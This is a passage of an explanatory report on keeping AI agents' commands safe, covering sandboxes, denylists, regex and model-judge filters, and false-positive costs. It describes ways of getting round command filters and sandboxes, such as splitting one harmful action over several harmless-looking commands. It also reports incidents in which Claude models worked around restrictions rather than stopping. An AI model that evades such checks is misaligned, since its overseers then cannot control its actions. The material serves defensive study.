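The program now supplies the name separately, and the database treats it as a single value. It looks for a patient whose whole name is `Ana' OR name = 'Ben` and finds nobody, while O'Brien's appointment appears correctly. GitHub's *Thinking beyond SQL injection* (2022) shows the same method in Java. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* lists this method first among the defences and "strongly discourages" escaping all the input instead, since a developer who escapes by hand has to get the database's rules exactly right. Similarly, a script in a browser can assign text to an element's `textContent` property, which displays the text without parsing it as HTML.

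Some parts of a query can't be placeholders, such as the name of the column to sort by in many databases. For these parts, OWASP's *C3* recommends careful exact-match validation or manual escaping. The clinic's program could accept only `name` or `time`.

Commands can work in much the same way. Here is a Python program that prints a message written by the model, first with a shell and then without one:

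    subprocess.run("echo " + message, shell=True)
    subprocess.run(["echo", message])

If the message is `Clinic at 9:00; date`, the first version prints the reminder and then today's date, because a semicolon separates two shell commands. The second version starts `echo` directly and gives it the message as one argument, so it prints the message exactly as written. OpenStack's *Use subprocess securely* recommends this change. According to Python's documentation, every character is safe to pass this way, except that Windows may start its own shell when the program is a batch file.

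An argument list stops a shell from reinterpreting the text, but the program that receives it still interprets it by its own rules. If the model supplies `-n` as a file name, `cat` treats it as the option to number lines instead of looking for a file called `-n`. If the program is Python and the argument is code to run, the list gives almost no protection. Parameters and argument lists work when a developer has written the command and the model only fills in values, but they don't help when the model writes the whole command or query. In one of OWASP's scenarios, a user asks a chatbot for a query that deletes every table in a database, and the chatbot writes a correctly formed query that does so.

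### A fixed list of actions

A developer can avoid model-written commands by letting the model only choose from actions that the developer has already programmed. The clinic's model might return this:

    {"action": "send_reminder", "patient": 417, "time": "09:00"}

A schema states which fields and values the program accepts. Here, the action must be `send_reminder` or `list_visits`, the patient must be a whole number, and the time must be one of the clinic's slots. The program refuses anything else. If the request matches the schema, an `if` statement selects the code for that action, so no text from the model becomes part of a command. MITRE's *MID 072* describes a similar method for database queries, in which a fixed list of choices keeps commands in a user's input out of the final query.

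The schema protects the clinic only if the actions are narrow. Many coding agents have a tool whose single argument is a shell command, so a request can fit the schema and still contain any command. Even with narrow actions, the program has to check that this user is allowed to send patient 417 a reminder.

### Sandboxes and least privilege

Coding agents have to run commands that nobody wrote in advance. A sandbox lets them do so in an environment that restricts files, network connections and privileges. This works because an ordinary program can open a file or connect to a website only through the operating system, which can block the attempt.

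Earlier examples referred to `/etc/timezone` by several names, including a relative path and a symbolic link. If the sandbox makes the `/etc` folder read-only, an attempt to change the file fails whichever name the command uses, because the operating system works out which file the name refers to when opening it. The attempt also fails whether it comes from `echo`, Python or a saved script.

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains why the agent's own software is the wrong place for this limit. That software can examine a command before it starts, but it can't monitor or control what happens once the command starts another program. The operating system applies its rules to every process in the sandbox, however it started.

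The rules should permit only the access a program needs to do its job, a principle called least privilege. This matters because, as OpenAI's *Sandbox security* notes, code from an agent can use any files, credentials and network connections available in its environment. Least privilege also stops the query that deletes every table, because the database will refuse the deletion if the chatbot's account can only read.

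NVIDIA's red team considers three limits mandatory for coding agents: blocking connections to unknown sites, blocking writes outside the project folder, and blocking changes to configuration files, even inside that folder. Configuration files need this protection because they can contain commands that other software runs outside the sandbox. With limits like these, NVIDIA expects denylists of commands to be redundant, though still useful as a backup if someone misconfigures the sandbox. Pattern filters therefore still have a role, but a smaller one than their defenders propose.

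### Claude Code's sandbox

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes a sandbox around the shell commands the agent runs and any processes those commands start. The sandbox uses an isolation tool called bubblewrap on Linux and the built-in Seatbelt system on macOS.

| Resource | Default inside the sandbox | How a user can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing files | The working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added | Permit or forbid particular paths |
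| Reading files | Nearly the whole computer, including files that hold credentials | Forbid particular paths, or block folders that hold personal files |
| Network | No sites are on the approved list | Approve sites in advance or when a command needs them |
| Credentials | No special protection | Hide them or replace them with placeholders |

A command in the sandbox can't connect to the internet directly. Its connections go through a proxy, a separate program outside the sandbox, which checks the site's name against the approved list. By default the proxy doesn't read encrypted traffic, so it controls where data goes but not what the data contains. Anthropic warns that approving a broad domain such as `github.com` can let a command leak files.

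The proxy also lets a command use a password without having it. The command gets a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real password in requests to approved sites. The login still works, just as agents' tasks still worked with SlotGuard, but the method requires extra configuration, including letting the proxy decrypt the traffic.

Claude Code still matches patterns in one place. Some tools don't work inside the sandbox, so the user can list commands to run outside it. Claude Code compares the list with the text of the whole command line, so a script that calls a listed tool doesn't match and stays in the sandbox. A missed match here usually just makes a legitimate command fail, whereas with a denylist it lets a harmful command run.

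Permission rules still check a command's text before it starts, while the operating system's sandbox restricts the running process "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests". Because the sandbox limits the damage, Claude Code can run most sandboxed commands without asking the user.

Claude Code's sandbox doesn't cover the agent's built-in tools for editing files and fetching web pages, or the external tool servers the agent starts. On Windows, it works only if the user runs Claude Code in a Linux environment. Anthropic says the sandbox isn't a complete isolation boundary.

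### The access that useful agents need

An agent needs some access to be useful. The clinic's assistant has to read appointments and contact patients, and a coding agent has to download packages and test programs. Docker, a common tool for running software in containers, doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, and neither do most database clients. A user who needs these tools has to let their commands run outside the sandbox, with the user's full access to the computer.

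Defenders reply that a developer can usually grant narrower access. If a tool needs one more folder or website, Anthropic recommends allowing just that and keeping the tool in the sandbox. NVIDIA proposes a similar arrangement, in which an agent has free access to the project apart from its configuration files, can use a list of specific exceptions, and must ask the user for anything else. Some files stay blocked even with approval. This reduces the access an agent needs, but the clinic's assistant will always need the appointments, which an attacker might want.

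Inconvenience also leads people to turn the protection off. Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user enables it. If it can't start, commands run without it by default, and if a command fails inside it, the agent may retry the command outside. In some modes the user has to approve the retry, unless an allow rule already covers the command. Outside auto mode, a rule that allows any Python command would therefore let a failed script rerun without the sandbox and without a prompt.

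Companies can choose different defaults. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the coding agent Codex starts with its sandbox on, network access off and writing limited to the project. Codex also has an option that removes both the sandbox and the approval prompts. OpenAI labels it "not recommended", and employers can block it. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the company's own settings, which require the sandbox and allow connections only to expected sites unless someone approves a new one. Anthropic lets administrators set similar restrictions, and they can also prevent Claude Code from starting without its sandbox. A person working alone has no administrator to enforce these restrictions and may be tired of approval prompts.

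### When permitted actions do harm

A sandbox enforces only the limits it has been given, and those limits can still permit something harmful. The clinic's assistant is allowed to read appointments and send messages, so it can send one patient's appointments to another patient.

Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) describes tests by Elad Meged of Novee Security on agents that respond to proposed code changes in public projects. In Anthropic's own project, the software approved a command because it looked safe, then published the command's output by default. Together, these steps revealed secrets. Anthropic fixed each route that Meged reported, but he kept finding others. The last one needed no connection to an attacker's server, so a list of approved websites wouldn't have closed it.

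The best response is to remove the secrets before the agent starts. OpenAI does this in the online version of Codex, where secrets are available during setup but not while the agent works. This protects passwords, which the agent can often do without, but not the appointments that the assistant needs for its job.

Files can also carry an effect out of a sandbox. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, July 2026) reported that programs outside the sandboxes of four coding agents could act on files that the agents were allowed to write inside them. The makers fixed most of the flaws, but according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them*, Google left two unpatched because it judged them hard to exploit. Cohen and colleagues recommend forbidding everything by default, guarding configuration files that can start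 programs, and running helper programs under the agent's own restrictions where possible. Claude Code and Codex already protect some configuration files inside the project, but a fixed list of protected files, like any denylist, can be incomplete.

### Text that harms its reader

Some text causes harm when a person believes it. If a model tells a patient to take four tablets instead of one, the patient will still see the wrong dose after the output is escaped. OWASP gives the example of a model that recommends a nonexistent software package, after which a developer downloads malware. NVIDIA excludes misleading output from its guidance on sandboxes and treats it as the user's responsibility.

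A web page can escape a harmful command so that the browser only displays it, but the reader may still copy it into a terminal, where it runs with all the reader's privileges. Claude Code has a sandbox, but commands that users type themselves usually run outside it.

Defenders of sandboxes can fairly say that sandboxes never offered protection against bad advice. OWASP's remedy for the invented package is to review the code and verify the suggested packages. A pattern filter could help with copied commands by adding a warning beside the text without changing it. It would not help with the tablets, because a wrong dose looks just like a right one, so somebody has to compare the dose with the prescription.

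## How much harmful output gets through

Almost any denylist will have gaps because many commands can have the same effect. Three studies from 2026 measured the size of these gaps in different ways. Their figures vary widely, mostly because the studies differed in who wrote the rules and which commands the filter had to catch.

### Denylists from real projects

Chen and Lin collected 1,709 denylists, containing 13,332 rules in total, from settings files on GitHub, where many software projects publish their code. The coding agent was Claude Code in 1,000 projects, OpenCode in 573 and Codex in 136. Most of the projects were small, and only 11 had 1,000 or more stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like.

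For each list, Chen and Lin worked out which of seven file operations it blocked: reading, writing, creating, deleting or copying a file, changing its permissions, and changing its owner or group. Suppose the clinic's list forbids `rm`, the usual command for deleting files. The list then blocks deletion in some form. If the computer has any other command that can delete the same file, and the list doesn't cover it, deletion is "incompletely blocked". For each operation, they calculated a rate:

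    rate = lists that block one command for the operation but miss another
           ÷ lists that block at least one command for the operation

A list that blocks no command for an operation doesn't count, since its author may never have wanted to forbid it.

To find the missing commands, Chen and Lin gave a language model the documentation for programs on a standard Debian Linux system and asked how each could perform the operations. They ran every proposal in a sandbox. A read command passed if it printed a random string they had put in a file, and a delete command passed if the file was gone. When a proposal failed, the model received the error message and could try again, up to five times. The resulting list may therefore omit some working commands, but it includes only commands that worked in the sandbox.

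Among lists that blocked some form of an operation, between 69.0% and 98.6% missed at least one equivalent command, depending on the operation. This miss rate stayed above 44% for every agent and every level of project popularity. The most popular projects did best on four of the seven operations, but there were so few of these projects that a single list changes the rate by at least nine percentage points.

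Experts also miss commands when they write these lists. Claude Code's auto mode has a built-in list of programs that can run arbitrary code. A user's allow rule can't approve these programs without a check by the model judge. Chen and Lin found that the list omitted a standard tool that can also run arbitrary code, and reported this to Anthropic.

The next table shows how many more commands a list would have to block on the test computer to close the gaps.

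| Operation | Fewest | Average | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a file | 200 | 217 | 222 |
| Writing to a file | 5 | 97 | 106 |
| Creating a file | 63 | 98 | 180 |
| Deleting a file | 38 | 54 | 58 |
| Copying a file | 27 | 39 | 40 |
| Changing permissions | 1 | 3 | 13 |
| Changing owner or group | 7 | 11 | 12 |

In an afternoon, a careful developer could finish a list of rules that block permission changes. Blocking file reads as well would take 217 more rules. The average list has about eight, so adding them would make it almost 30 times as long.

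### Why the lists have gaps

Chen and Lin tested three explanations. One is that authors don't know the missing commands exist. If so, obscure commands should be missing more often than familiar ones. By Debian's popularity ranking they were, but popularity made almost no difference for deletion.

Authors may also leave out a command on purpose because it has other, legitimate uses. Chen and Lin found that commands that can perform several of the seven operations got past a median of 664 lists, while those that can perform only one got past a median of 281. They take this as support for the explanation, but the evidence is weak because the count covers all seven operations together. A command that can perform several therefore has more chances to get past a list, whatever the author intended.

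The last explanation is that authors overlook commands whose abilities aren't obvious from their main purpose. Chen and Lin checked this against TLDR pages, which are short, volunteer-written summaries of common uses. Among commands whose summary mentioned the operation, 40.1% were missing equivalents, compared with 5.7% of the others. They therefore reject the explanation and conclude that most of the missing commands have openly documented abilities. That conclusion doesn't follow from the percentages alone, because the second group may be so much larger that it still contains most of the missing commands.

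If developers don't know enough commands to block, software could help them write a longer list. Chen and Lin's search, which could serve as a model, took three hours and cost $25. A longer list wouldn't help with a command that the agent needs for its ordinary work, because blocking it would stop the work as well.

### What the denylist figures measure

The 98.6% rate is the share of lists that miss at least one harmful command, not the share of harmful commands that get through. The study didn't measure how often agents use the missing commands. The figures matter most if an attacker can read the list and control which commands the agent proposes, as Chen and Lin assume, because that attacker needs only one missing command. The first condition is easy to meet for these projects, since their lists are public on GitHub.

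A command that gets past the denylist doesn't always run. Unless an allow rule covers it, the agent normally asks the user or a model judge to approve it. This provides some protection, although the testers in Anthropic's study approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

Chen and Lin also had to infer what each author wanted. Someone who forbids `rm` may only want to stop the model from deleting files out of habit, and the list may be enough for that. A rule against a download program could count as an attempt to block file creation, because a download creates a file. Chen and Lin would have needed to interview the authors to settle such cases.

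Other choices make the figures too low. The model probably missed some commands, and the study left out network operations, such as sending a file to another computer. The study also assumed that the agent matches its rules without error, so the figures don't count mismatches between the filter and the shell.

None of the lists used regexes. The agents check whether a command starts with a fixed string or matches a pattern in which an asterisk stands for any text. A regex can match more spellings of a command than these patterns can, but one that lists programs by name still misses any program its author forgot. So the main result probably also applies to regex denylists written one program at a time.

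### Regexes, a model judge and CARE

A list with many gaps may still catch most of the commands it checks. Liu and colleagues tested this more directly by comparing their checker, CARE, with other filters on 220 dangerous and 329 safe shell commands. CARE scores what a command does and which files it touches. Most of the dangerous commands came from a public library of tests that imitate known attack techniques, and most of the safe ones came from a collection that pairs English requests with commands.

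A set of 22 regexes caught 38 of the 220 dangerous commands, or 17.27%. A larger four-layer rule system, which Liu and colleagues rebuilt from another team's published design, caught 57.27%. A language model that judged every command caught 67.27%, and CARE caught 75.91%. Granite Guardian, a small safety model from IBM, caught 82.27% but also blocked nearly half of the safe commands.

Liu and colleagues calculate that if an agent issued 10,000 commands and 100 of them were dangerous, CARE would miss about 24 of the dangerous ones. The 22 regexes would miss about 83 at the rate they achieved in the test.

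CARE's own rate depends on its thresholds. With the stricter setting, which blocks anything that scores 0.10 or more, it caught 96.82% of the dangerous commands but also blocked almost a quarter of the safe ones.

The regexes did much better on some other sets of commands. For these sets, Liu and colleagues report F1, the score that combines detection and false alarms:

    F1 = 2 × caught ÷ (2 × caught + false alarms + missed)

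Each set had equal numbers of dangerous and safe commands, so the F1 scores and false positive rates are enough to calculate how many dangerous commands were caught.

| Dangerous commands | Total | 22 regexes | Model judge | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 220 | 38 (17%) | 148 (67%) | 167 (76%) |
| Ordinary programs put to harmful use | 69 | 24 (35%) | 61 (88%) | 41 (59%) |
| Disguised commands | 250 | 98 (39%) | 245 (98%) | 222 (89%) |
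| Published exploit code | 123 | 86 (70%) | 88 (72%) | 66 (54%) |

On exploit code, which demonstrates how to attack a known software flaw, the regexes caught 20 more of the dangerous commands than CARE and raised two false alarms to CARE's ten, for an F1 of 81.52 against 66.33. Liu and colleagues explain that such code often contains the same few destructive commands in their usual form, which a keyword rule can match without any context. Defenders of pattern filters have this case in mind when they say that rules stop copied attacks.

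The model judge caught more attacks than CARE on all three sets other than the main one. This isn't clear from the F1 scores because the judge also blocked between a fifth and a quarter of the safe commands in those sets, so its F1 was sometimes lower than CARE's or only slightly higher. On this evidence, a developer who cared only about missed attacks would prefer the judge.

### Whether 22 rules are a fair test

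Liu and colleagues wrote the 22 regexes to cover the most serious kinds of destruction and data theft. The main test includes many other kinds of attack, such as changing a computer's settings so that a program keeps running after a restart. The regexes were not written to cover those attacks, so they can be expected to miss them. CARE had 139 pattern rules as well as its other information.

The source of CARE's rules also gave it an advantage. Liu and colleagues took 92 of the 139 rules from MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques, and 137 of the 220 dangerous commands came from a library organised around the same catalogue. The researchers kept closely related commands out of their tuning data but accept that some overlap is possible.

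A dedicated team can do better than 17% with a longer list of regexes. Yang's 174 rules caught most of the agent actions in a different test, though they did much worse on unfamiliar cases. The 17% is therefore a fair measure only of a short list that nobody has adapted to the test.

But more rules wouldn't explain all of CARE's lead. When Liu and colleagues removed its 139 patterns, CARE still caught 60.91% of the dangerous commands in the main test, more than three times as many as the regexes. They didn't test the patterns alone, which would have been the best comparison.

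### What happened when the commands ran

Some dangerous commands fail because of a spelling mistake or a missing program, so blocking them prevents no harm. Liu and colleagues therefore asked a language model to carry out harmful tasks and ran the resulting 600 commands in a sandbox. They define realised harm as the share of commands that get past a filter and run successfully.

| Filter | Commands blocked | Commands that ran successfully |
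|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 449 (74.83%) |
| 22 regexes | 49 | 436 (72.67%) |
| Four-layer rule system | 190 | 333 (55.50%) |
| CARE | 232 | 315 (52.50%) |
| Model judge | 256 | 308 (51.33%) |
| CARE without its model | 324 | 224 (37.33%) |
| Granite Guardian | 431 | 158 (26.33%) |

The regexes blocked 49 commands, but only 13 of those would have succeeded. Counting the blocked commands in its log would therefore make the filter look almost four times as useful as it was. CARE without its model prevented 225 successes, about half of the total.

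With its model switched on, CARE let through 91 more successful commands. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model, which had also written the attack commands, may have been a poor judge of its own phrasing. They didn't test this explanation by using a different model as the judge.

These figures are meant to compare filters, not to estimate damage in real use. The sandbox had no internet access, so an attack that needed an outside server couldn't succeed. A command can also run successfully without doing serious harm.

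### Two averages from one benchmark

Taneja and Weber tested whether their resolver, which sorts commands into classes by their consequences, still recognises rewritten commands. They used eight techniques to rewrite actions of undisputed class in 59 ways that kept the same effect, and included five unchanged commands as controls. The resolver passed a case if it assigned a class at least as severe as the original's.

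It recognised all five controls and 44 of the 59 rewritten commands. Taneja and Weber calculate the average in two ways:

    equal weight for each case:       44 ÷ 59 = 75%
    equal weight for each technique:  sum of the eight rates ÷ 8 = 52%

The gap arises because 35 of the 59 cases come from two techniques that leave the original command intact inside a longer one, and the resolver recognised all 35. It recognised only 9 of the 24 cases from the other six techniques. The number of cases per technique depends on how the benchmark generates them, not on how often people use the technique, so Taneja and Weber use 52% as their headline figure, a candid choice for a company testing its own product.

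Neither average measures an attacker's chance of success, because an attacker who can try several techniques will keep the one that works. The resolver recognised none of the three cases that used the hardest technique. Four of the eight techniques also have only three or four cases each, so a single case can change a technique's rate by 25 or 33 percentage points.

### Harm spread over several commands

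The hardest technique to catch spreads one action over several commands. The resolver misses it because each command looks ordinary on its own. At the clinic, for example, one command copies tomorrow's appointments into a folder called `outbox`, where a member of staff will collect them. Another emails everything in `outbox` to all the patients, which is how the clinic sends its newsletter. If the agent runs the first command and then the second, every patient receives the full list of tomorrow's appointments.

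A checker that examines only the current command must treat it the same way whatever came before. If it allows both commands because each has a proper use, it also allows the sequence that causes the leak. If it blocks either one, the clinic loses a command it needs. Better patterns can't avoid this tradeoff, because the harmful sequence and the harmless uses contain the same text.

To detect the leak, the checker would need a record that the appointments are in `outbox` when the second command arrives. Taneja and Weber deliberately left out such a record so that an auditor can resubmit a command and get the same answer. They leave a checker that keeps track of earlier commands to future work. Liu and colleagues point out that each step must still pass the checker, which helps only if at least one step looks suspicious on its own.

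### Leaks without an attacker

Most of these tests used commands that somebody had written or chosen to do harm. In Taneja and Weber's study, an agent using Claude Sonnet 5 had to install each skill from its written instructions and confirm that it worked. Only 2 of its 144 commands matched the instructions word for word. This result is relevant to whether a model with no attacker behind it will mostly write commands in their usual form, as a defender could argue.

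The agent added options, combined separate steps and split single steps into several. In one case, the instructions gave a single command that downloaded and ran an installer. When that command failed, the agent downloaded the file with one command and displayed it with another. Without being asked, it had begun to spread the action over several commands, a form the resolver can't recognise.

An earlier run gave nearly the same result, with 3 of 93 commands matching the documentation word for word. A list of exact strings copied from the documentation would therefore miss almost everything the agent did. The experiment doesn't show how often a broader pattern would fail, and none of the agent's changes led to a more severe class of action. The experiment also covered only one model on one day, with instructions that Taneja and Weber selected because they included more than routine commands.

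In a related trial, the agent attempted a seriously risky action, usually running code from the internet, in 23 of 53 skills, and the resolver stopped it every time. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about how often the resolver misses risky actions, because the same resolver appears to have classified which actions were risky. Any it failed to recognise wouldn't have been among the 23.

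A model may also look for a way around whatever blocks it. Anthropic's October 2026 report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, attributes most of its incidents to "persistence", in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). One restriction was much like a pattern filter. Anthropic had limited the length of requests to some web tools, partly to block injection attacks, and several models got around the limit, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

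These incidents don't establish a rate, and Anthropic considers their effects minimal. But they weaken the assumption that only an attacker will look for forms the rules don't cover. An agent trying to finish its task may treat a refusal as another error to fix. On Chen and Lin's test computer, a typical blocklist meant to prevent reading a file left more than 200 other commands to try.

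## How much legitimate text is lost

Rule A turns "echocardiogram" into "cardiogram", a mistake that matching only whole words would prevent. Rule B can lose text even when it works exactly as its author intended. Suppose the clinic's receptionist asks how computers find one another, and the assistant writes:

    Your computer checks /etc/hosts before it looks up an address online.

`/etc/hosts` is a text file that pairs computer names with addresses, and beginners' lessons on networks often mention it. If the filter blocks the reply, the receptionist gets no lesson. If it strips the match, the receptionist reads "Your computer checks before it looks up an address online", which is grammatical but omits the file name it was meant to teach.

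### Mentioning a command and issuing one

Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. "Echo the greeting" uses the word "echo", while "'Echo' has four letters" only mentions it. Writing about computers is full of mentions, in tutorials, exam questions and error reports. Even a warning against running a command usually has to contain the command.

A rule that matches a string wherever it occurs treats a warning against running a command the same as an instruction to run it. If a test contained every string twice, once as a mention and once as an instruction, the rule would get exactly one of each pair right. A developer could add exceptions, such as ignoring a match that follows "never run", but people can mention a command in many other ways without telling anyone to run it.

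Language models can use the surrounding words, but they also make this mistake. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) tested models on hate speech and misinformation, which people often quote to rebut. The models' average error rates ranged from about 12% to 37%, and a model that mistook mention for use was also more likely to misclassify the rebuttal as harmful. Those models are now old. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) tested models on misogynistic messages with the abusive word hidden, so that only the context could separate abuse from criticism of it. The best model, a simple statistical one, correctly passed all 72 messages that condemned the word, but it also passed 14 of the 72 that used it as abuse.

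Whether a command runs often depends on where the text is sent, because a shell would run a line that a web page would only display. A developer can therefore avoid many false positives by applying the rules only to text sent to an interpreter. Some would remain, because a command can mention another command. For example, rule A would block `grep echo lesson.txt`, which finds the lines of a file that contain "echo".

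*Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) includes such look-alikes in a set of 2,643 invented tool calls. Examples include a deletion quoted inside a note, a move to the trash, and a dry run, which shows what a command would do without doing it. The set also contains calls that nobody could label from their text alone, because the correct label depends on facts such as whether a code repository belongs to the project.

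### The Substack editor

In April 2025 the blogger scalewithlee (2025) reported on the forum Hacker News, in *Writing "/etc/hosts" breaks the Substack editor*, that anyone who typed that path in a draft on the newsletter platform Substack got an error. The original blog post is titled "When /etc/h*sts Breaks Your Substack Editor", with an asterisk in place of the "o".

The filter in this case acted on human input, not on a model's output. Commenters blamed a web application firewall, which searches requests to a website for strings common in attacks. One commenter said that standard rules against SQL injection cause the same trouble on any site that discusses databases, and that adjusting the rules takes so much work that owners are tempted to turn them off.

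The editor still had a similar fault eight months later. Willison (2025), who writes a newsletter about language models, had included an explanation of a SQL injection attack in a draft. The editor would not save the draft and showed only a "Network error". After ChatGPT found the forum discussion, Willison identified the cause, deleted the example and sent the newsletter two days late.

In *Cannot type "/ etc / hosts" (without the spaces)*, Basu describes the same problem on a science forum. Basu could paste in the contents of a hosts file but not type its path. The firewall's message at least listed "a certain word or phrase" among the possible causes, and another member suggested posting a screenshot.

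These cases show how a false positive affects a writer, but not how often false positives happen. They matter for AI output because a firewall checks text regardless of who wrote it. If a program posted a model's lesson on `/etc/hosts` through the same editor, the same rule would apply to it.

### When most blocks are mistakes

A filter can have a very low false positive rate and still be wrong almost every time it blocks something. This happens when harmful output is rare, because even a small percentage of the harmless commands can outnumber all the dangerous ones.

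One of the rule systems that Liu and colleagues compared with CARE shows the effect. They modelled it on CLAWGUARD, the checker by Zhao and colleagues. It caught 24.55% of the dangerous commands in their main test and blocked 0.30% of the safe ones. Suppose a company's agents issue 100,000 commands, of which 10 are dangerous:

    dangerous commands caught:     10 × 0.2455       ≈ 2.5
    dangerous commands missed:     10 − 2.5          = 7.5
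    harmless commands blocked:     99,990 × 0.0030   ≈ 300
    share of blocks that are right:  2.5 ÷ (2.5 + 300)  ≈ 0.8%

A person who reviewed every block would read about 120 harmless commands for each dangerous one.

The answer depends heavily on the assumed share of dangerous commands. Let p be that share, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate. Then:

    share of blocks that are right = dp ÷ (dp + f(1 − p))

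| Dangerous commands per 100,000 | Caught | Harmless commands blocked | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | 300 | 0.8% |
| 100 | 25 | 300 | 7.6% |
| 1,000 | 246 | 297 | 45% |
| 10,000 | 2,455 | 270 | 90% |

At these rates, if about 1.2% of commands are dangerous, half of the filter's blocks are correct. In the test, 40% of commands were dangerous, so 54 of its 55 blocks were correct. The same filter could therefore look almost perfect in a test but produce almost nothing but false alarms in real use. Liu and colleagues accept that public data can't show the true share of commands that are dangerous. In their example of 100 dangerous commands among 10,000, CARE would also block about 90 harmless ones.

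The 0.30% rate is also uncertain because it comes from one blocked command out of 329. On three other sets, the same rules blocked between 2.90% and 5.20% of the safe commands. At 5.20%, the 100,000 commands would produce about 5,200 false alarms instead of 300.

The filter may still be useful. It blocks three commands per thousand (300 in 100,000), and stopping one disaster could matter far more than the time those blocks waste. That depends on how much harm each false alarm does, and so on whether the agent or its user can still finish the job.

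### Rules block little, and some models block a lot

Liu and colleagues measured the loss of legitimate text with 300 ordinary requests for shell commands, such as counting the visitors in a website's log. Every request was legitimate, so every block was a false positive. The agent had a single attempt at each task in one version and up to five turns in another.

| Filter | Safe commands blocked, main test | Safe commands blocked, three other sets | Tasks completed, one turn | Tasks completed, five turns | Blocks over five turns |
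|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 57.3% | 65.3% | 0 |
| 22 regexes | 0% | 0–1.6% | 56.7% | 63.7% | 5 |
| Rules modelled on CLAWGUARD | 0.3% | 2.9–5.2% | 56.0% | 65.3% | 12 |
| Four-layer rule system | 0.3% | 0–1.6% | 57.0% | 65.3% | 3 |
| CARE | 0.9% | 8.1–13.0% | 57.0% | 65.3% | 4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 1.2% | 4.4–6.5% | 54.7% | 62.3% | 45 |
| Model judge | 11.2% | 22.0–25.2% | 50.0% | 57.7% | 176 |
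| Granite Guardian | 45.9% | 56.9–62.8% | 36.7% | 49.3% | 529 |

The 22 regexes blocked none of the 329 safe commands in the main test, while the model judge blocked 37 and Granite Guardian blocked 151. The regexes blocked no safe commands partly because they blocked so few commands of any kind, and they missed most of the dangerous ones. A filter with no rules would also block no safe commands, so this result alone doesn't show that the regexes work well.

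Models differed from one another much more than the rule systems did. Llama Guard 3, a safety model from Meta, blocked four safe commands in the main test. Granite Guardian blocked many more, and *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) gives a possible reason. On harmless prompts that contained words typical of attacks, Granite's false positive rate rose from 1.77% with one such word to 10.62% with three, while two other safety models made no such errors. If Granite reacts to shell commands in the same way, it partly shares the weakness of a keyword filter.

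The choice of safe commands also favoured the regexes. The safe commands in the three other sets came from a pool of 547. Liu and colleagues selected 377 of these to exclude strings that a simple regex would flag, and chose the other 170 as deliberate traps that contained such strings. A developer can't use either group to estimate how often such strings occur in an agent's ordinary work.

All the items in these tests were also bare commands intended for a shell. Pattern scanners do much worse on writing about commands. *SkillGate* (2026) ran two of them on 1,500 harmless skill files. One wrongly flagged 756 files (50.4%) and the other 261 (17.4%), because both matched security vocabulary in ordinary documentation. When a language model reviewed the second scanner's results, false alarms fell to 11, though only with the threshold that worked best on this test.

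A model judge can therefore produce more false positives than pattern rules when it checks bare commands, but it can prevent false positives in documentation, where many matches only mention a command. A developer can't assume that either result holds for a filter on chat replies, which often mix explanations with code.

There is little direct evidence about such filters. In *Beyond Static Sandboxing* (2026), a filter based on Llama Guard 3 checked the text of models' replies for dangerous instructions. It passed all the harmless replies, but the test included only three. The test in *Parallax* (2026) included 50 legitimate agent actions, such as installing a package or sending an email. The default settings blocked none of them and the strictest blocked 18. A classifier trained on the text of prompt injections, which look different from an agent's actions, caused 14 of those blocks, and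 a second model caused the other four. The hand-written rules caused none, as with the regexes in the CARE comparison.

### From a blocked command to an unfinished task

More turns give an agent the chance to recover from a false positive, but they also give the filter more commands to block. With one turn, Granite Guardian blocked 131 of the 300 requests, and the agent completed 62 fewer tasks than it did with no filter. With five turns, the gap narrowed to 48 tasks, but Granite Guardian blocked 529 times and the agent used nearly three turns per task instead of 1.7. With the model judge, the gap barely changed, from 22 tasks to 23.

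The number of blocked commands was a poor predictor of how many fewer tasks the agent finished. The rules modelled on CLAWGUARD blocked 12 commands over five turns, and the agent finished as many tasks as it did without a filter, presumably because it found other commands that worked. The regexes blocked five commands, yet the agent finished five fewer tasks. Differences this small may be due to chance.

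*TACT-Bench* (2026) tested a guard that held some calls until the agent had completed a required step, such as asking the user to confirm. In 1,242 harmless conversations, the guard held 175 authorised calls and let them through later. It never approved another 147, spread over 101 conversations, and the agent failed in 100 of those conversations. A delay that someone can resolve therefore does much less harm than a final refusal, at least when the task has only one proper way forward.

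Long tasks make even rare false positives hard to avoid. If a filter wrongly blocks a harmless command with probability f, and its errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in n harmless commands is:

    1 − (1 − f)^n

If errors were independent, a task of 50 commands would have a 14% chance of at least one error at a rate of 0.30%, and a 99.7% chance at the model judge's 11.25%. Real errors aren't independent, because an agent that often repeats one kind of command will meet the same rule each time, so some tasks will run uninterrupted while others stop repeatedly.

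### False alarms in a more careful checker

Taneja and Weber's resolver tests whether a dangerous word is in a position where it could take effect, so it should handle text that only mentions the word better than a plain regex does. Its record shows that handling such mentions is still hard.

During development, Taneja and Weber tried two further rules on the 29,257 skills that a registry's scanners and judge had all rated clean. A rule for data sent to a fixed web address matched 4.4% of the skills, and a rule for passwords or keys written directly into a command matched 1.5%. They dropped both because ordinary software sends data to fixed addresses all the time and an operator would soon tire of the interruptions.

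Those percentages aren't quite false positive rates, because a rule's match in a clean skill can be correct. The resolver's rule against downloading and running code matches 2.25% of the same clean skills, a higher share than one of the two rejected rules matches. Taneja and Weber kept it after checking by hand and finding most of its matches correct. They never checked the two rejected rules this way, and they admit that the comparison is uneven.

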